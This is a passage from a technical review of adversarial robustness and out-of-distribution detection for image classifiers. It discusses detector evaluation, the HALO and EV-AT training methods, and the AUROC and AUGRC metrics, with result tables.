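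The rule would fail on attacks that stop early, such as Capelli and colleagues' DeepFool images, because confidence is low on these images, as it is on unfamiliar photographs. Noisy photographs of known objects might also look like attacks. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, average confidence on such photographs was 38 percentage points higher than accuracy, and blurring often changed the predictions. An attacker can also target the consistency score. When Kalita and Singh modified PGD to favour stable predictions, 86% of attacks with a limit of 8 levels still changed the label, and detection fell from 76 to 67.

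The problem is easier when a detector examines many images together. *USAD* (2026) tested whether a detector for attacked batches also wrongly flags harmless changes in the data, using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes. The detector flagged 7.77% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, and its scores separated them from PGD batches with an AUROC of 99.96. But CIFAR-10.1 contains only known classes, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar objects. The detector also needs a batch, so it can't be used in a system that must decide about one image at a time.

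*TASTE* (2026) also evaluated detectors on unfamiliar classes, corrupted images and three kinds of attack. Existing methods' results varied with the kind of abnormal input, as Capelli and colleagues also found. This suggests that combining detectors could help identify which kind an input is, but the tests compared each kind only with benign data.

### How a high score can hide confusion

The following invented results illustrate what separate comparisons with benign data can miss. A detector sorts 100 images of each kind:

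| True kind (invented) | Named benign | Named OOD | Named adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 94 | 4 | 2 |
| OOD | 8 | 52 | 40 |
| Adversarial | 10 | 45 | 45 |

This detector flags 92% of OOD images and 90% of adversarial ones while rejecting only 6% of benign images. But it correctly classifies only 97 of the 182 abnormal images it flags as OOD or adversarial, or 53%, where guessing between the two would give about 50%. Its overall accuracy is 64%, well above the 33% expected by chance, mostly because it recognises benign images. Measuring three-way separation requires a table like this one or the AUROC between OOD and adversarial images.

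The mix of images in the test set also affects how often an alarm is correct. In the table, 45 of the 87 images labeled adversarial are adversarial. If the same detector processed a million images a day, of which 10,000 were OOD and 100 were attacked, it would label about 23,800 images adversarial, and only 45 of them would be attacks. A security team would have to check about 530 images to find each attack. DeCLaW would have a similar problem, since it misclassified 7% of unaltered images as attacked. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, only 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

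AUROC does not depend on how common each kind of input is, so it does not show the effect of those proportions. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the AUPR when OOD inputs are rare, but an AUPR applies only to the proportions in the test data. Attackers can change the proportions in deployment by sending more images.

The three categories also overlap. "OOD" usually describes what an image shows, while "adversarial" describes what somebody did to it, so a house number that an attacker has altered so that a classifier labels it a ship belongs to both. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) considers attacks that can make an OOD image look benign or a benign image look OOD. A test with three exclusive labels has no correct answer for the altered house number. Two separate outputs, one for unfamiliar content and one for deliberate changes,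 would avoid this problem.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 unaltered photographs selected because they fooled an OOD detector. The photographs are OOD under the definitions used here, but the case is less obvious because the selection was adversarial.

Images with natural noise or blur fit none of the three categories well. An ideal system would still classify a slightly blurred ship as a ship. Capelli and colleagues' test treats corrupted images as inputs to detect, so a system can lose points for accepting an image that it labels correctly. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) covers corrupted, adversarial, OOD and misclassified inputs with a single approach, and cites evidence that corruption and adversarial attacks are forms of the same phenomenon. If so, telling them apart may require evidence about the sender as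 well as the image.

Researchers also differ in how they count failed attacks. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks fail and leave the image practically unchanged. A detector that perfectly recognises the 60 successful attacks would have an AUROC of 100 if researchers counted only those, but 80 if they counted all 100. Capelli and colleagues counted only successful attacks on images that the network had originally classified correctly. DeepFool changed the label of only 53% of such images on their vision transformer, so their DeepFool detection results cover about half of the attempted attacks. Kopetzki and colleagues counted every altered image as one the detector should catch. Malinin and Gales used only successful attacks for the AUROC, but counted failed attacks in the defender's favour in the joint success rate.

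A failed attack does not reduce a classifier's accuracy, but it may matter as much to a security team as a successful one because it reveals that somebody is trying to fool the classifier. However, the image may contain little evidence of the attempt. In the test with nine attacks, the transformer often failed to recognise one version of C&W because many of the attack's attempts had stopped early and left the images almost unchanged. This problem disappeared when the researchers excluded the failed attempts.

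A network can separate the groups in a test without learning the difference between unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. If every OOD image is a house number and every adversarial image comes from PGD, it can learn to recognise digits and PGD's noise pattern instead. A better test would use objects and attacks absent from training. It would also include attacked versions of the OOD images, so that the network could not use the object shown to predict whether an image had been attacked.

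### Should the network reject an adversarial input or classify it correctly?

Unlike an OOD image, an attacked ship still has a correct label, but researchers disagree about whether a network should try to give it.

Kopetzki and colleagues argue that the network should classify adversarial inputs correctly. A person still sees a ship in the attacked image, so the change has no meaning and the network should ignore it. They also want the network to keep separating benign from OOD images after either kind has been altered. By this standard, the network should treat attacked ships and house numbers the same way as unaltered ones, and it wouldn't need a third category to determine its response.

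Rejecting every image that looks attacked also lets an attacker stop a system from working by making small changes to ordinary images. Classifying those images correctly would avoid this problem. Whether rejection is better than a wrong label depends on what happens after the rejection. A website can send a suspicious upload to a moderator, but a self-driving car that rejects an image of a stop sign must still either brake or keep going immediately.

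The argument for rejecting adversarial inputs is that networks still can't classify them reliably. A system that can't identify an attacked image of a ship can at least avoid labelling it a cat. Rejection can also alert the operator to the attack, whereas a correct, confident classification gives no sign of it. But Tramèr's theorem implies that reliable rejection isn't much easier to achieve than reliable classification.

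Abbasi and Gagné prefer that the network reject some adversarial images and classify the others correctly, because rejecting every attack would require a diverse collection of attacks for training. Grosse and colleagues likewise counted an attacked image as an error only if the network neither rejected it nor gave it its original label.

Malinin and Gales's 2019 target is meant to produce both outcomes on the same image. The operator could then use the label, reject the image or investigate it, depending on the application. This works only if both parts of the output are reliable, but in their tests a determined attacker could usually change the label.

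## Can one network keep both its labels and its rejections reliable under attack?

Adversarial training teaches a network to label attacked images correctly, but an attacker can also target the uncertainty score the system uses to decide which images to reject. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) used a small artificial example to argue that robust labels don't by themselves make rejection robust.

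### Robust labels without robust rejection

Each input in the example has two coordinates instead of thousands of pixels. Each of two known classes fills a square with sides of 3 units, and outlier training data fill two more squares. An attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 1.5. The areas that attacked class points and attacked outliers can reach don't overlap, so a perfect classifier and detector is possible.

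Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained four small networks to label the class points correctly and to give both classes equal probability on the outliers. The networks differed only in which points the developer attacked during training:

| Attacked in training | Correct labels under attack | Rejection of attacked outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | fails | fails |
| Class points | holds | fails |
| Outliers | fails | holds |
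| Class points and outliers | holds | holds |

The second network corresponds to ordinary adversarial training with some outliers added. It learned to be uncertain inside the outlier squares, but its loss did not cover the area around them. An attacker could therefore move an outlier from (−4, 4) to a point such as (−2.5, 2.5), where the network was not trained to be uncertain.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue more favourably, in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, that adversarial training for labels also protects the uncertainty score, with no special defence. An adversarially trained network is less confident to begin with, and an attacker can move its entropy over a narrower range, which they call the uncertainty span. Their tests on existing robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet supported this.

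The two positions are compatible, because a narrow span limits how far a score can move but doesn't separate benign inputs from OOD ones. If benign images have an entropy of 1.0 and OOD images 1.1, an attacker who can move each score by only 0.1 can still reverse their order.

### HALO's loss

Earlier methods had added attacks to outlier training. ACET, from Hein and colleagues' work on ReLU networks, attacks the outliers and trains the network to assign equal class probabilities to the attacked versions. ATOM uses an extra class for outliers and attacks some of them. ALOE attacks both benign images and outliers. ATD trains a separate network on features from an adversarially trained classifier to distinguish benign inputs from outliers, some of which come from a generator.

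HALO builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training with one loss term for correct labels on unaltered images and another for agreement between the outputs on unaltered and attacked images. HALO applies the same idea to outliers. If p(x) is the list of class probabilities for an input x, and δ is a change within the attack limit, the two parts of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = -\ln p_y(x) + \lambda_a \max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big] - \lambda_h \ln p_{\tilde y}(x+2\delta)$$

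$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outlier}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[p(x)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big] + \lambda_a \max_{\delta}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big]$$

The total is the benign part plus γ times the outlier part. By default, the outlier weight γ is 2, the agreement weight λ_a is 3 and the helper weight λ_h is 0.5.

The first benign term is ordinary cross-entropy. The first outlier term is ln K − H, which is zero when all classes have equal probability and 2.30 when a ten-class network is certain of one class. The agreement terms use the same formula in both parts but produce different attacks. When the network gives "cat" 98% probability on a benign image, the largest change usually comes from making "cat" less likely, which raises the uncertainty. When it gives all classes equal probability on an outlier, any change to those probabilities makes it more confident. Training therefore covers both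 attacks that cause needless rejections and attacks that get unfamiliar inputs accepted.

Adversarial training can push class boundaries further from the training images than the attack limit requires. The last benign term, the helper loss, addresses this side effect. The developer doubles the attack's change and trains the network to label the resulting image ỹ, the label an ordinary network gives to x + δ. This discourages the network from ignoring changes beyond the limit. A similar term for outliers made detection worse, so HALO doesn't include one.

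### HALO's results

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with TIN-597 as outliers and tested on six OOD datasets. The attacks used 40 PGD steps with a limit of 8 brightness levels. The attacks targeted the rejection score, which was entropy for most methods, the extra class's probability for ATOM and the separate detector's output for ATD. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the six datasets.

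| Method | No attack | Benign images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM (extra class) | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES (no outliers) | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

ATOM behaved like the third network in the artificial example. Training on attacked outliers gave its extra class some resistance to attacks on OOD images, but almost none to attacks on benign ones.

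The results for TRADES support Ledda and colleagues. TRADES trains a network only for labels, but its detection fell far less under attack than Outlier Exposure's. It also did better under attack than ALOE, which trains on attacks against both benign and OOD images. Training on both kinds of attack is therefore not enough on real images, and the form of the loss matters too. But TRADES separated benign from OOD images poorly even without an attack.

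A more controlled comparison left out HALO's helper loss and gave HALO and TRADES the same agreement weight. Adding the outlier terms raised the average AUROC from 71.9 to 90.2 without an attack and from 46.3 to 58.8 when both kinds of image were attacked. The outlier data and the attacks on them were added together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

ATD's averages depend heavily on MNIST digits, which it detected almost perfectly. Without MNIST, its AUROC when both kinds of image are attacked is 39.6, compared with 58.8 for HALO. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspected that ATD's detector had overfitted to such simple images.

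The attacks on HALO seem to have been reasonably strong. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 120 lowered HALO's AUROC by less than 0.1. Attacks transferred from ATD and a gradient-free attack did less damage than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking.

HALO gives up some detection performance on unattacked images in exchange for robustness. Its AUROC on unattacked CIFAR-100 photographs was 83.4, compared with 90.6 for Outlier Exposure. It classified 84.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 47.6% under AutoAttack. The corresponding figures for TRADES were 80.6% and 48.0%, so HALO's outlier terms didn't noticeably reduce classification accuracy.

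HALO worked much less well with CIFAR-100 as the benign data. Its AUROC with CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data was 68.2 without an attack and 24.1 when the attacker altered both the benign and the OOD images. TRADES scored 31.9 under the same attack, and no method did better than chance on any OOD dataset. The number of classes explains only part of this, since keeping just the first 25 classes of CIFAR-100 raised HALO's two scores only to 74.1 and 30.7. With German traffic signs as the benign data, HALO separated the signs from photographs of textures with an AUROC of 94.3 when both were attacked.

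Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested attacks on labels and attacks on rejection separately. They reported no attack aimed at both at once, so HALO's success rate against such an attack is unknown.

### Selective classification and AUGRC

HALO rejects inputs to filter out unfamiliar ones. A system can also reject inputs from known classes when it is likely to mislabel them, which researchers call selective classification. The share of inputs it accepts is its coverage, and lowering the uncertainty threshold reduces both coverage and the number of accepted inputs that it mislabels.

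AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, and lower values are better. The generalised risk is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and mislabels. Suppose a network makes five predictions which, from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As the system accepts them one by one, the generalised risk is 0%, 0%, 20%, 20% and then 40%. The area under the line through these points is 12%. It would be 8% if the two wrong predictions had been the most uncertain.

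AUGRC depends on how many mistakes the network makes as well as on how it ranks them. If a is the accuracy and A is the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones by their uncertainty, then

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

A perfect ranking removes the first term but not the second, because at full coverage the system accepts every mistake. A network can therefore lower its AUGRC by classifying more accurately, even if its uncertainty predicts its mistakes less well.

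### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, developed evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) for selective classification under attack. As in other evidential networks, each concentration is the evidence for a class plus one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha_0} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big] + \lambda_a \max_{\delta} D\big(\ln\alpha(x),\, \ln\alpha(x+\delta)\big)$$

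The first term is cross-entropy on the unaltered image. Cross-entropy usually leaves the precision undetermined, but here no concentration can fall below one, so the network needs a high precision to be confident. With ten classes and no evidence for the wrong ones, giving the correct class a probability of 92% requires a precision of 110. The second term is the usual penalty on evidence for wrong classes, computed from α̃, in which the correct class's concentration is set to one.

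Both the attacker and the developer use the third term. The attacker uses PGD to find the change to an image that most alters the logarithms of the concentrations, and the developer then trains the network to make its outputs for the original and changed images agree. D is a modified KL-divergence from earlier work on adversarial training. The agreement weight λ_a is 20, and λ rises to at most 0.1.

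The logarithms put changes in evidence on a sensible scale. If an image of a cat has concentrations (101, 1, 1), lowering the first to 91 barely affects the prediction, while raising the second to 11 increases the probability of "dog" from 1% to 10%. Both concentrations change by 10, but their logarithms change by 0.10 and 2.40.

Agreement between the logarithms also constrains both the label and the precision. Sournac and colleagues proved that if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, the precision changes by at most a factor of e^ρ and each class probability by at most a factor of e^{2ρ}. For ρ = 0.1, the changes are at most about 11% and 22%. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will achieve a small ρ.

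### How much EV-AT improves

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same large network, four kinds of data augmentation and three training runs for each. The table averages the results on unaltered images and on AutoAttack images with a limit of 8 levels. TRADES-AWP is TRADES with adversarial changes to the network's weights during training, which EV-AT also uses. IKL-AT uses the same divergence as EV-AT but compares ordinary logits.

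| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 68.05 | 7.85 |
| Plain, with weight changes | 68.07 | 8.02 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90 | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.29 | 7.68 |
| EV-AT | 71.84 | 6.52 |

IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training but had a worse (higher) AUGRC. Higher accuracy lowers AUGRC if uncertainty ranks predictions equally well, so IKL-AT's uncertainty must have separated mistakes from correct predictions less well. Adding weight changes to plain adversarial training had a similar effect, although average accuracy hardly changed.

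EV-AT had the best average on both measures, but much of its advantage over plain adversarial training came from making fewer mistakes. Plain adversarial training had a higher AUROC, which measures the ranking alone, with three of the four kinds of augmentation. With Cutout, which masks part of each training image, plain adversarial training scored 91.5 and EV-AT scored 89.7. EV-AT did improve the ranking compared with TRADES-AWP, which scored 86.6 with Cutout.

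EV-AT's advantage was less consistent on CIFAR-100. With basic augmentation, IKL-AT had better accuracy (47.9% against 46.9%) and a better AUGRC (17.5 against 18.0). With Cutout, EV-AT led again. It also beat IKL-AT on Tiny ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 when the attacks had an L2 limit.

Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced parts of EV-AT to see which mattered. These results are for CIFAR-10 with AugMix, which blends differently altered copies of each training image.

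| Version | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete EV-AT | 71.51 | 6.67 |
| No agreement term | 20.11 | 37.67 |
| Agreement between concentrations, without logarithms | 67.32 | 10.26 |
| Agreement between mean class probabilities | 64.64 | 10.43 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy instead of the evidential loss | 69.56 | 7.88 |
| No weight changes | 68.46 | 8.21 |
| Ordinary label attack in training | 71.26 | 6.38 |

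Without the agreement term, the network never trains on attacked images, so a collapse under attack is unsurprising. But accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 86.9% to 39.3%. That version apparently had trouble learning to classify at all, so the drop to 20.11 probably overstates how much the agreement term contributes to robustness.

The last row is more surprising, because training with an attack aimed only at changing the label gave a slightly better AUGRC than training with the attack on the evidence. Most of the benefit seems to come from the evidential loss and from agreement between the logarithms, not from the specialised attack.

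### Did the tests attack the rejection score?

EV-AT's training attack can change the precision as well as the label, but the test attacks were standard PGD and AutoAttack, which are designed to change the label. The results therefore don't show what happens when an attacker targets the rejection score.

AutoAttack may also make rejection look easier than it is. With Cutout, EV-AT's AUROC for detecting mistakes was 96.1 under AutoAttack, well above its score on unaltered images. One likely reason is that the standard AutoAttack program returns the original image whenever its attacks fail. Correct predictions are then on unaltered images and mistakes mostly on attacked ones, which makes the two easier to separate.

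A test with 100 steps of PGD supports this explanation. On average, PGD left EV-AT with about four percentage points more accuracy than AutoAttack did, which should have improved its AUGRC. Instead, with Cutout, the AUGRC on attacked images worsened from 10.4 under AutoAttack to 13.1 under PGD, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 78 by the formula above. Every method in the comparison had a worse AUGRC under PGD than under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack was the weaker test of rejection even though it was the stronger test of labels.

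EV-AT's lead over TRADES-AWP on attacked images also shrank in the PGD test, from 0.75 to 0.27 with Cutout. With AugMix, the lead was only 0.12, far less than the variation between TRADES-AWP's training runs. Part of the drop may come from the rejection score, because the PGD test used entropy for every method. Sournac and colleagues define EV-AT's score as entropy, but their main results seem to use a different score, since EV-AT's AUGRC on unaltered images was 2.64 there and 2.85 in the PGD test.

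Ledda and colleagues describe a suitable attack by Galil and El-Yaniv. It leaves every label unchanged but lowers the network's confidence in its correct predictions and raises its confidence in its mistakes. Accuracy stays the same, but the system can reject inputs it labeled correctly and accept ones it mislabeled. Ledda and colleagues also propose measuring the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can reach for each image, which would cover both attacks that raise uncertainty and attacks that lower it.

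The main EV-AT tests measured how well the system rejects its own mistakes on known classes, including in images with noise or blur. They didn't use unfamiliar objects either. EV-AT trains without outliers, so nothing in its loss trains it to be uncertain about an unfamiliar object such as a house number, whether or not the image has been attacked.

### Agreement or difference?

EV-AT and Prior Networks both output a Dirichlet distribution, but they treat attacked images in opposite ways. EV-AT trains the network to give an attacked image the same concentrations as the original. HALO also trains for similar outputs before and after an attack. Malinin and Gales's 2019 method instead trains for a much lower precision on the attacked image, so that the system can flag it. One network can't fully meet both aims for the same image, and which is better depends on whether the system should classify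 attacked images correctly or reject them.

Sournac and colleagues also describe EV-AT as moving attacked images towards higher entropy, so that the system rejects more of them. No term in the loss directly rewards higher entropy on attacked images. If an attack can push an image across a class boundary, the network can reduce the disagreement between its predictions for the original and attacked versions by becoming less certain about both, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

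### The penalty on wrong evidence

Combining evidential networks with adversarial training can also fail if the penalty on wrong evidence is too strong. Pandey and colleagues first used single-step FGSM to attack evidential networks trained only on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low as the attack grew stronger, so it didn't reveal the attack. A larger penalty raised vacuity on the attacked images but lowered accuracy.

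Pandey and colleagues trained evidential networks on FGSM images, with weights of 0.1 and 1.0 on the penalty for wrong-class evidence. The results were sensitive to this weight. The standard networks struggled to learn and performed poorly on attacked test images, which Pandey and colleagues attribute to the same vanishing gradients as in ordinary evidential training. The penalty lowers evidence for the wrong classes without raising it for the correct one, so it can push more training images towards zero evidence. Their extra loss term for correct-class evidence let the networks keep learning.

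EV-AT's penalty weight of at most 0.1 is at the lower end of this range. Sournac and colleagues also found that accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at intermediate weights, while uncertainty estimates on unaltered and corrupted images kept improving as the weight grew. Tuning the weight only on unattacked images could therefore make the labels less accurate under attack. Pandey and colleagues report no attack aimed at vacuity, so their experiments don't show which weight would best protect rejection.
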